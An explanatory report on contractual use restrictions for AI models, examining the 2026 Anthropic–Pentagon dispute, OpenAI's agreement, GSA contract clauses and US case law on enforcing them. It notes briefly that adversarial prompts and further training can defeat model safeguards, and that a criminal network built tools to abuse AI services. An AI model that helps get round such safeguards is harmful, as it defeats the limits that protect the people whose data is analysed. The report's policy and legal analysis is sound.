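# Contractual use restrictions on AI models: do they reduce harm or relocate responsibility?

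## What a use restriction is and what it would take for one to reduce harm

A use restriction is a contract term that forbids a customer from using a product for stated purposes, whether or not the law forbids them. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, forbids mass surveillance of Americans. In contract talks that reached a crisis in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on American citizens, including location data, according to anonymous sources in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*.

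Data brokers sell records of this kind. US agencies treat them as publicly available information, which they may acquire and analyse without a search warrant, according to a 2022 intelligence report described by The Spokesman-Review. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with scattered records. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked for an explicit contract ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and that the Pentagon refused. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer use the model for anything the law allows. Where the law permits an agency to buy these records, limits on how it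 uses AI to analyse them have to come largely from the AI vendor.

### The forms a restriction takes

Most users encounter use restrictions in an acceptable use policy, a developer's standard published list of forbidden uses, which its terms of service or licence makes binding. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a survey of 30 developers, distinguishes these policies from model cards, which are fact sheets that list uses a developer considers out of scope but create no enforceable duty. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, covers everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or inside another company's product. It prohibits tracking people's location without their consent, even "through analysis of previously collected data", which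 includes location data that a user has bought. Anthropic wrote this rule alone and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

Large customers negotiate their own terms. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for government customers. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as a use the company may allow, while the ban on domestic surveillance stays. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). An amendment of 2 March rules out deliberate tracking of US persons, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. A negotiated term can therefore loosen the public policy for one customer, or spell out a case that a general policy leaves open.

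Outsiders seldom see these terms. The Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Anyone who judges a developer by its published policy may therefore be relying on rules that do not apply to its most consequential customer.

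Use restrictions are weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. The developer puts the restrictions in the copyright licence that comes with the download. Klyman says such a licence is hard to enforce because lawyers disagree about whether model weights can be copyrighted, the developer has few ways to observe what happens on someone else's machine, and people who got the model second-hand may be out of the developer's legal reach. Klyman still expects companies to mostly comply, because their lawyers would rather avoid the legal risk of breaking a licence.

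### Who has a contract with whom

Several firms may stand between a model's developer and the people the model affects. Claude reached classified military systems through Amazon's cloud and through Palantir, an integrator. An integrator builds another firm's model into a system and sells that system to the end user.

| Party | In the Claude case | Has a contract with |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Cloud host, integrator, sometimes the end user |
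| Cloud host | Amazon Web Services | Developer, and whoever runs the model on its servers |
| Integrator | Palantir | Developer or cloud host, and the end user |
| End user | The Pentagon | Integrator, sometimes the developer |
| People affected | Those whose records the model analyses | None of the above |

A limit reaches parties further down this chain only if each contract along the way includes it. Anthropic (2024), in its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, bound the customer to the acceptable use policy and required it to answer reasonable requests for information about its use. The customer also had to make "reasonable efforts" to hold its own users to the policy. An integrator could fully meet that duty and still have a customer who broke the limit.

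The Pentagon had access to Claude both through a direct prototype agreement with Anthropic and through Palantir's system. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that in such an arrangement, a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the integrator may govern how the military uses the model in the field, instead of the developer's direct agreement. That separate agreement may carry different rights and remedies. Someone drafting a use restriction has to know which contract would cover the forbidden use, and public reporting on military deals often leaves that unclear.

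The people in the last row have not agreed to anything. Tillipman notes that these agreements bind only the parties who signed them, whereas a statute binds everyone. A person whose movements appear in a bought dataset would have to rely on constitutional or statutory protection, and the buyer exploits a gap in that protection.

### How a seller can enforce a limit

A seller enforces a use restriction after a breach, by claiming a penalty or ending the contract. This restrains a customer only if the term is clear enough for both sides to recognise a breach, the seller finds out about the breach, and the seller has a contract with the party responsible. Losing the product or paying the penalty must also be worse for that party than obeying the limit. OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon violates the terms. Tillipman objects that the conduct would already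 have occurred by then. The seller may also be unable to end the contract. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

Technical enforcement blocks a prohibited use as someone attempts it. It usually relies on a safety stack, the layers of protection a provider runs around a model, including trained refusals, access controls and classifiers (separate models that flag or block forbidden content in requests or answers). OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack in the Pentagon deployment and supplies the model only through the cloud, never on devices in the field. Tillipman thinks this could be the most meaningful protection in the deal because it could stop the conduct that matters as it happens.

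A technical block works only if the provider controls the machines or the software layer in front of the model, and can recognise the forbidden use from what passes through that layer. Surveillance is hard to recognise this way. A request to list the phones that visited two addresses in the same week looks much the same whether the phones belong to soldiers on an exercise or to people who attended a protest. The customer must also be unable to remove the block, by trickery or by bargaining. Klyman collects research showing that adversarial prompts and further training can defeat safeguards. An example relevant to bargaining is a January 2026 strategy memo from the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, which directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications.

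Monitoring works by having someone detect a forbidden use and stop it while it is happening, or at least before it happens again. This requires access to usage records, reviewers who understand the context, and the authority to cut off the customer. On a classified network, the reviewers also need security clearances, and OpenAI says it will have cleared engineers and researchers involved.

Anthropic monitors for violations of its policy and may warn users or slow, suspend or terminate their access. Yet in its lawsuit against the government, Anthropic said that the policy gives it no special ability to control or oversee government operations (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because it was answering the charge that it posed a risk to military systems. If the statement is accurate, Anthropic's limit on surveillance depended heavily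 on the government's good faith. A seller that can terminate a contract but can't see how its model is used may have to rely on a journalist or a whistleblower to learn of a breach.

### The comparison that matters

A restriction reduces harm if less harm occurs with it than would have occurred without it. The harm that would have occurred without it can't be observed, so it has to be inferred from an estimate of what the customer, rival suppliers and the courts would have done if the seller had imposed no limit.

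If Anthropic's refusal holds in the location data example, the Pentagon could still run the same analysis on another company's model. This is substitution, in which a blocked customer gets the same capability from another supplier. The refusal then prevents harm only during the months before the replacement works, or to the extent that the replacement does the job less well. There was probably some gap of this kind in February 2026, when an official conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). But OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic, and the gap may have closed since.

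The estimate can also rise, because one company's refusal can affect how a competitor's model is used. OpenAI added its wording on commercially acquired data only after a public backlash that Anthropic's refusal had helped provoke. If that wording changes what the Pentagon does, some of the harm prevented is attributable to Anthropic's refusal.

The ban may have had nothing to prevent. OpenAI reported that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If that is true, the department would fully comply with a ban, but the ban would make no difference. The Decoder's anonymous sources point to the opposite conclusion, and both accounts come from parties with a stake in the matter. The size of the effect therefore depends on the customer's intentions, which outsiders cannot check.

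The comparison should also include harm that the restriction itself causes. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can shut out researchers who test models for faults and can block beneficial uses. A refused customer might also turn to a supplier with weaker safeguards in all areas.

Developers and commentators more often have counts of prohibited uses or banned accounts, but neither count shows whether a restriction reduces harm. Klyman's survey found that developers of open-weight models list more prohibitions on average than their closed competitors, although they are the least able to enforce them. One explanation he offers is that developers give up little by adding a prohibition that nobody can apply. A count of banned accounts has no denominator. It can rise because misuse grew or because detection improved, and it does not show whether the banned users gave up, opened new accounts or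 went elsewhere. It also leaves out customers whom the policy deterred. Accounts also differ in how much harm they can do, since a single government account could process the movements of millions of people.

### Prevention or blame-shifting

Defenders of use restrictions claim that they deter, delay and set norms. Deterrence is most plausible for companies, which have lawyers and assets; Klyman adds that most users have no interest in forbidden content and may follow a policy that nobody enforces. Delay is useful if someone uses the time, such as a legislature that has yet to decide what agencies may do with data they buy. The norm-setting claim rests on cases like OpenAI's amendment, where one seller's public refusal made it harder for another to accept weaker limits. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that use restrictions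 are also ordinary commercial practice, but regards it as a failure of governance that contract negotiators are settling such questions instead of legislatures. A defender can accept that criticism and still prefer a contractual limit to none.

Critics say use restrictions let the seller collect the revenue while the customer takes the blame. Klyman calls acceptable use policies a way to shift responsibility and liability from developers and distributors to users. His clearest example is Meta's Llama licence, which requires users to cover the cost of third-party claims against Meta arising from their use of the model. The developer gives up little by forbidding uses it cannot observe, and after an incident it can cite the clause.

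Anthropic's conduct fits the critics' account poorly in one respect. It kept two restrictions even though doing so lost it federal contracts and led to a supply chain risk designation, a US government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which excludes it from covered contracts. In its complaint, the company estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in near-term revenue were in jeopardy. The stand also won it customers. Tillipman records that a user boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. The episode does not establish the company's motives, which in any case would not show how much surveillance it prevented.

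The critics' argument is also incomplete, because moving responsibility can itself reduce harm. It does so when the person made responsible is able to prevent the harm and will be punished for failing to. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person with authority to make changes to review a medical recommendation before it reaches a patient, and makes that person responsible for its accuracy. A doctor can catch a wrong dose, and a court or licensing board can penalise a doctor who didn't check. Klyman's counterexample is a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help in self-harm. Making that user responsible for the output protects nobody, and it may weaken the developer's reason to fix a fault it was best placed to fix.

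The Pentagon fully meets the first condition because it decides what its analysts do with a file of location records. Whether it meets the second is doubtful. In Tillipman's reading of the OpenAI agreement, the government interprets the laws that define the limit, and a contractor who disagrees must use a dispute process that may end months or years after the use. The people whose locations are in the file may never learn that anyone looked at their records.

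## Wording the limit and deciding who interprets it

If a Pentagon analyst runs a model over purchased location records, whether that breaks a use restriction depends on a few words in the contract and on who interprets them. The drafter can prohibit the analysis outright or refer to existing law, and can define a term such as "surveillance" or leave it open. The drafter can also define a breach by what the user intended or by what the model produced. A contract that refers to law should specify whether it means the law at signing or the law as it changes over time. The choice of interpreter matters most, because a party that decides what the terms mean can undo the other choices.

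### What published policies prohibit

Most acceptable use policies are lists of flat prohibitions. Klyman's survey, now dated, shows how differently 30 developers worded theirs as of April 2024. He went through the policies line by line and gave each prohibited use its own category unless the wording nearly matched an existing one, which produced 127 categories. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them and OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, while Reka, a smaller company, had only 15.

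Disinformation appeared in 26 of the 30 policies. Only seven mentioned surveillance and only seven mentioned weapons, the two subjects of the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Klyman counted explicit wording, so some of the other policies may have covered surveillance under a broader privacy rule, which 21 policies had. A user accused of surveillance under such a rule could more easily dispute the accusation.

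Klyman also found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. The vendor both writes and interprets a public policy. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but it does not require providers to enforce them.

Vendors have used that freedom to loosen their rules. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on surveillance and weapons work a year later, as Biddle recounts. Anthropic's current rule against tracking people's location without consent shows how specific a flat prohibition can be. It covers data already collected, so a user cannot avoid it by arguing that a broker did the collecting. The rule depends on consent, regardless of the user's purpose or whether the data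 was bought legally. For a government customer, though, negotiated terms may replace this rule.

### The terms Anthropic sought and the terms OpenAI accepted

Anthropic and OpenAI both negotiated with the Pentagon about the same two uses but chose different structures. According to Tillipman, Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the power to enforce them. The company maintains that its Pentagon contracts never included either use. Its demands are public only in outline, except for the bulk-collection ban that Axios reported.

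OpenAI's February agreement lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", then sets limits by referring to laws and the department's own policies. When the department handles private information in intelligence work, it must comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches, and several other authorities. The model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where a law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

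The March amendment added a sentence that reads more like a prohibition. The department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, though the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" qualifies the ban. OpenAI published a further sentence alongside it, which states that the department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring of US persons, including by buying or using commercially obtained personal information.

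| Drafting choice | Anthropic's reported demand | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, after the March amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or reference to law | Explicit prohibition | Reference to law and department policy | Prohibition "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased data | Ban on bulk collection of public information | Not named | Named |
| Test of breach | Not public | Whether monitoring is "unconstrained" | Whether surveillance is intentional |
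| Interpreter | Vendor keeps the power to enforce | Government, in Tillipman's reading | Government, in Tillipman's reading |

### How the wording handles purchased data

Suppose the analyst works at a military command and asks the model to work out who meets whom from a year of phone location records covering an American city. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, argues that the law leaves wide room for this kind of work. In their account, an agency can do what it wants with data it buys from a company. The main exception is certain phone location data, which the Supreme Court protected in 2018. But that case concerned records investigators obtained from phone companies by court order, and agencies treat records bought from a broker differently. A government lawyer and a civil liberties lawyer could disagree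 in good faith about whether the analyst is acting lawfully.

The bloggers think cost used to be the strongest protection against mass surveillance. No agency could read every message sent in a month to find the ones that mentioned a dissident. A model can do that, and could then give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

Under the February text, "all lawful purposes" lets the analyst proceed if the government's view of the law is right. The one sentence that might stop the work forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The department could argue that monitoring is constrained if it requires a supervisor's approval, and that records anyone can buy are not private. The last phrase seems to tie the ban to the laws listed just before it, and those laws may not stop an agency from analysing data it has bought. Astral Codex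 Ten found nothing in this version that would prevent such use.

The March amendment is an improvement because it names commercially obtained data. An analyst who follows one American's phone from record to record is deliberately tracking that person, and the department has agreed in writing that the clause forbids this. Recording the customer's interpretation at signing is worth copying, because it makes it much harder for the department to argue later that analysing purchased records is not surveillance at all.

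The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap. Suppose the analyst is looking for a foreign agent's contacts, and the model returns the movements of several thousand residents, nearly all of them American. Tillipman warns that the parties could then argue over whether the ban covers only purposeful monitoring of Americans or also information about them that a broader task produces incidentally. Compliance would depend on how the department describes the task. She writes that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" without a definition or a procedure for such incidental results.

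US intelligence agencies have relied on this distinction before. Astral Codex Ten explains that an agency that taps an undersea cable for foreign communications may keep the American messages it picks up "incidentally", and may later search them for a particular person. It adds that officials use the word "collecting" only for the search. This allowed a Director of National Intelligence to deny under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. The published parts of OpenAI's agreement do not define "domestic surveillance", so the department could make a similar argument about a model's output.

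Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental outputs or applying controls whenever such outputs appear. A drafter following her advice could prohibit any output that identifies US persons from bulk commercial data, whatever the purpose of the query. A rule based on outputs is easier to audit than one based on intent, because an output can leave a record even when the intent behind it may not. But the rule would also prohibit work that few people would oppose, such as locating Americans who need evacuation from a war zone. The drafter would have to add exceptions, which the parties could then dispute.

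The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is harder to assess. Tillipman thinks it may either reinforce the prohibition or limit it to what those laws already forbid. She leans towards the second reading because the rest of the agreement defines its limits by reference to authorities that the government interprets. On that reading, the ban does not cover buying and analysing the records if doing so is lawful. But the sentence about commercial data counts against her reading. It would achieve very little if it covered only conduct that was already illegal, and courts generally try to give every term in a contract some effect. A drafter could avoid the dispute by replacing the phrase with "whether or not applicable law permits it".

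The agreement's reference to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not protect the people in the location records. It could matter only if someone used the analysis to choose targets for a weapon. Even then, the directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten objects that it never defines "appropriate", a term the government has called flexible. OpenAI's clause only forbids the model to direct a weapon where some rule requires human control, so the limit is vague if that rule is vague.

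A restriction on who can use the service may be the most useful protection for the people in the records, because a vendor can check which agency holds an account far more easily than why an analyst ran a query. According to OpenAI, the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. This exclusion does not cover analysts at ordinary military commands, and OpenAI does not quote a contract term that contains the affirmation.

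### Law at signing or law as it changes

OpenAI argues that its contract protects against later changes to the rules because it refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". Even if Congress or the department later loosened them, use of the model would still have to meet the present standard. The company also argues that the contract explicitly excludes mass domestic surveillance from lawful use. It considers its terms stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract, partly because OpenAI keeps its own technical controls.

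Astral Codex Ten disputes the claim that the contract language freezes the law. Of the authorities in the published excerpt, only Directive 3000.09 carries a date that would identify a particular version; any year attached to a statute is part of its name. The opening permission refers to "applicable law" without a date. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told readers that the quoted language does not freeze federal law, and the expert the bloggers consulted agreed. A contract that names a statute would usually mean the statute as amended.

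The bloggers acknowledge two arguments for OpenAI's interpretation. Specific clauses tend to prevail over general ones, so the dated directive might override the broad permission, and the unpublished part of the contract may define "applicable law" as OpenAI describes. They are most confident that OpenAI's interpretation is far from clearly correct, and that leaving it unstated would therefore have been a serious mistake when one explicit sentence would have settled the matter.

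Freezing the law matters most for limits that rest on department policy, because the department can rewrite its own directives without asking Congress. It does much less for purchased data. If the law in February 2026 allowed an agency to buy and analyse location records, a contract that freezes that law would still allow it. A badly drafted freeze could work against the vendor if Congress later banned the practice and the customer argued that the old rule still applied. A safer clause would require the customer to meet the stricter of the law at signing and the law at the time of use, and would separately prohibit analysing such purchased data.

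### Who interprets the limit

Tillipman writes that under an "any lawful use" contract, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". An analyst's superiors ask the department's lawyers whether a use is lawful, the lawyers may be working from a classified opinion, and the work goes ahead. Any objection from the vendor comes too late to stop it.

The government can also interpret the law very broadly in its own favour. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush claimed that the president had inherent power to authorise bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Department officials threatened to resign over the programme, which later came under court supervision until Congress ended it. While the opinion stood, a vendor whose contract allowed "all lawful purposes" would have struggled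 to show a breach.

Letting the vendor interpret the limit also creates problems. The Pentagon does not want a supplier to switch off a system during an operation because its lawyers read a clause differently. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes that risk. Some critics of military AI also dislike companies deciding such questions. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says private corporations are making determinations in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to accept the government's position. Tillipman reports that he told employees they "do not get to make operational decisions".

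A contract could give the decision to a third party with security clearance, or let the customer's reading stand during an emergency and require a prompt review afterwards. The published part of OpenAI's agreement contains neither arrangement. A vendor that cannot negotiate either could still ask for notice whenever the customer's lawyers adopt a new interpretation of a listed authority. The vendor could then object before the new interpretation became routine, although notice would not stop the use.

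A vendor that openly disagrees with the department risks being removed as a supplier. A federal judge overturned Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, but the D.C. Circuit, reading a procurement security statute broadly, backed the department's removal of the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Vendors aware of this may accept the customer's interpretation even where the contract gives them grounds to object.

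### The Pentagon memo and the civilian clause

Department policy limited OpenAI's freedom to negotiate its "all lawful purposes" opening. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo gave the department 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. The memo's stated reason is that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Although the memo doesn't bind suppliers, a vendor that wants an additional restriction now has to persuade officials who have orders to refuse it.

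Tillipman thinks the memo's call for models free from usage policy constraints can reasonably cover refusals and filters as well as contract terms. That reading matters for OpenAI's published terms, which let the department use the model for all lawful purposes but give OpenAI full discretion over a safety stack that may block some of them. The terms leave this conflict open. A drafter who wants to keep the technical block should state in the contract that a refusal by the safety stack is not a breach of the permission.

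The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the buying for civilian agencies, set out to impose similar terms outside the military. Its first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), told contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. The contractor would have granted an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would have prevailed over conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm analysis, discussed these terms under the heading "Vendor safety policies are overridden". Tillipman quotes wording from the draft that would also have barred a system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

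Industry objected strongly. In June the agency issued a substantially revised version under a new title about safeguarding data (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Because it was issued as a deviation from GSA's acquisition rules, the agency could apply it before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

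For a vendor with use restrictions, the most important part of the final text is its order of precedence. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, though there are limits to what it replaces. An acceptable use policy is a contractor policy, but the clause overrides it only where the two conflict. The March draft clearly conflicted with use restrictions, because the government's licence covered every lawful purpose and the vendor could not refuse on policy grounds.

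*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause in detail and mentions neither of those provisions. The contractor must instead tell the government within seven days about any change that materially decreases the model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". That duty makes little sense unless the model is allowed to have guardrails. Refusals are therefore probably still allowed, and a restriction on lawful uses may be too if nothing else in the clause contradicts it. This evidence is indirect, so a vendor that depends on a particular restriction should get the contracting officer to confirm in writing that it stands. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, for example if it refuses too often.

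Undefined terms in the final clause also create a problem for vendors. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for "other factors determined by the Government". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that ideological content could mean very different things to different people, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The government decides what these terms mean, which is the same difficulty Tillipman finds in the Pentagon's undefined "domestic surveillance".

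GSA's clause also requires a contractor to report a material violation within 72 hours. A vendor could ask that the agency, in turn, promptly report any forbidden use it discovers, so that someone outside the agency would at least know about it.

### The contracts released in September 2026

The Intercept used freedom of information law to obtain more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's July 2025 prototype agreements with the four AI developers, including later amendments. Tillipman had asked in March what kind of contract OpenAI had signed, which the company had not then disclosed. The documents partly answer that question. They record OpenAI's move onto classified networks as an amendment, dated 27 February, to its existing prototype deal.

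The most contested passage, in an earlier version of that deal numbered P00003, lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must deliver and defines them as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also obtained a document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the signed contract contains the phrase. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not the final text. The records request had asked for final documents only, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. The Pentagon said the phrase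 appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which does not strictly rule out an earlier one.

OpenAI's explanation may well be right, since agencies do release the wrong file. But it confirms that the department asked for models that rarely refuse, a few weeks after Hegseth's memo. Whether or not anyone signed it, the passage also illustrates a drafting risk. A contract can prohibit domestic surveillance in one clause and, in its list of deliverables, define the product as a model that rarely refuses. The seller would then be obliged to weaken one of its means of enforcing its own limit. Anyone reviewing a use restriction should therefore read the technical specifications as closely as the prohibitions.

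The 27 February amendment has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. It also redacted the text of a section headed "System Oversight", which might show who watches for forbidden uses. Biddle found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks. OpenAI told him that its signed agreement contains its bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

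Outsiders cannot confirm that from the published excerpts. They do not know whether the full agreement defines "surveillance", whether "applicable law" means the law as of a fixed date, or which term prevails when the safety stack blocks a lawful request. They also cannot compare OpenAI's wording with the clause Anthropic proposed, so they cannot test OpenAI's claim that it obtained stronger terms than its rival.

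## Enforcing the limit in court

Suppose a data company buys access to a model, agrees not to use it to track people without their consent, and then does so with purchased location records. If the developer sues, it has to show that the company agreed to the term and broke it, and that the breach caused a loss a court can remedy with money or an injunction (an order to stop). If the company has passed the model or its output to someone else, the developer also needs a claim against that recipient, who never agreed to the term.

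Developers have hardly tested these restrictions in court. In the law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) report that developers had suspended accounts and threatened users, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms. They suspect that developers have not sued because they might lose.

### Agreement, breach and loss

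Agreement is usually the easiest part to prove. Most US courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, holds users to terms if they click "I agree" but not if they merely visit a site with terms posted somewhere on it. It treats a notice beside a sign-in button as an intermediate case.

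Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 tools they studied, so a developer can nearly always show a court written terms. The developer may still be unable to prove that the user accepted them. In 2024 a court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites, because Bright Data could reach the public posts without logging in. A developer should therefore require users to log in and click to accept the restriction before they can use the model.

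To prove the breach, the developer needs records that tie a named customer to the forbidden use. It may have them if the model runs on its own servers, but probably not if the model runs on the customer's.

Loss is harder to prove. Contract damages compensate the party that sues, but in the example the people the data company tracked suffered most. The developer may have lost only some staff time and suffered damage to its reputation that is hard to value. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be difficult to establish, particularly where the developer disclaims ownership of the output. A contract can fix a sum in advance, but US courts generally enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the loss. If the sum is high enough to deter a rich customer, a court could consider it a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

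A developer seeking an injunction doesn't have to put a figure on its loss, but it must usually show that money would not repair the harm. If the developer hosts the model, suspending the account has much the same effect and doesn't require a judge. A court order is more useful against someone who keeps returning under false names or who runs the model on their own machines.

The developer's own terms may also keep it out of court. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51 per cent of the terms they surveyed, many with an exception for intellectual property disputes. A claim about surveillance may fall outside that exception, so a private arbitrator could hear it. A developer that wants a public ruling should write a separate exception for breaches of its use restrictions.

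### The missing copyright

Software companies can often enforce limits on use through copyright. Copying a program requires the owner's permission, which the licence gives on conditions. A user who copies the program while ignoring a condition tied to the copyright infringes that copyright. Copyright also binds people who never saw the licence, which a contract cannot do. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers probably lack this tool, because copyright may not cover what they supply.

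The US Copyright Office protects only works with a human author, and in most cases it does not count writing a prompt as authorship. Developers generally give users whatever rights exist in the model's output anyway.

Whether copyright protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a closer question. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably one, since they specify how to turn an input into an output. Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers, but the two authors reply that it translates code a programmer wrote by hand, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The software that runs a model is probably protected, but users can replace it with another program. The two authors present all this as the likely outcome,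 and a court could disagree.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law, which is state law. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, since otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress left free for everyone.

Courts disagree about when copyright law displaces a contract claim. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit held that an ordinary two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022. The lyrics site Genius, which did not own the lyrics, had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, and the court held that copyright law displaced the claim. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected claims by the social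 media company X against Bright Data, reasoning that X was using its terms to build a private copyright system over other people's posts.

This argument most threatens terms that forbid training a competing model on a developer's outputs, because those terms directly control copying. Henderson and Lemley think that narrow terms about harmful uses are more likely to survive. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not cover, and Judge Alsup accepted that state privacy laws could still apply. A ban on tracking people seems at least as likely to survive.

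He also distinguished X's mass-market terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A restriction that a developer negotiates with a large company is therefore less likely to be preempted than the same words in a public policy. In the data company example, preemption is probably a smaller obstacle than proving loss.

Henderson and Lemley also examine the claims a developer might bring in place of contract, and find that they add little:

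| Claim | What the developer would have to show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute | The user had no authority to enter the system, or entered a part that was off limits | The Supreme Court held in 2021 that misusing access one lawfully has is not enough |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, anti-circumvention rules | The user bypassed a technical lock that protects a copyrighted work | The Copyright Office does not regard getting round a model's guardrails as circumvention |
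| Trespass to chattels, a claim for interference with property | In California, harm to the computers themselves | A forbidden request ordinarily does the server no damage |
| Trade secret law | The user obtained a secret by improper means | The law allows reverse engineering, and a claim over widely shared material needs an enforceable secrecy contract |

A later ruling was similar on two of these issues. In December 2025 a New York judge dismissed some of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). He held that copyright law preempted a state-law claim for unjust enrichment, and that Ziff Davis had not shown that website instructions telling bots not to scrape were a technical lock.

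OpenAI benefited from that decision as a defendant. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers train their models on other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those sites' terms. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly, others could use the precedent against it. This gives developers a reason not to pursue even a good claim.

### Suits and complaints since

In December 2024, several months before Henderson and Lemley's article appeared, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over abuse of an AI service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members built tools for abusing AI services, others supplied the tools, and users made forbidden content with them. The company said the conduct violated its acceptable use policy as well as US law.

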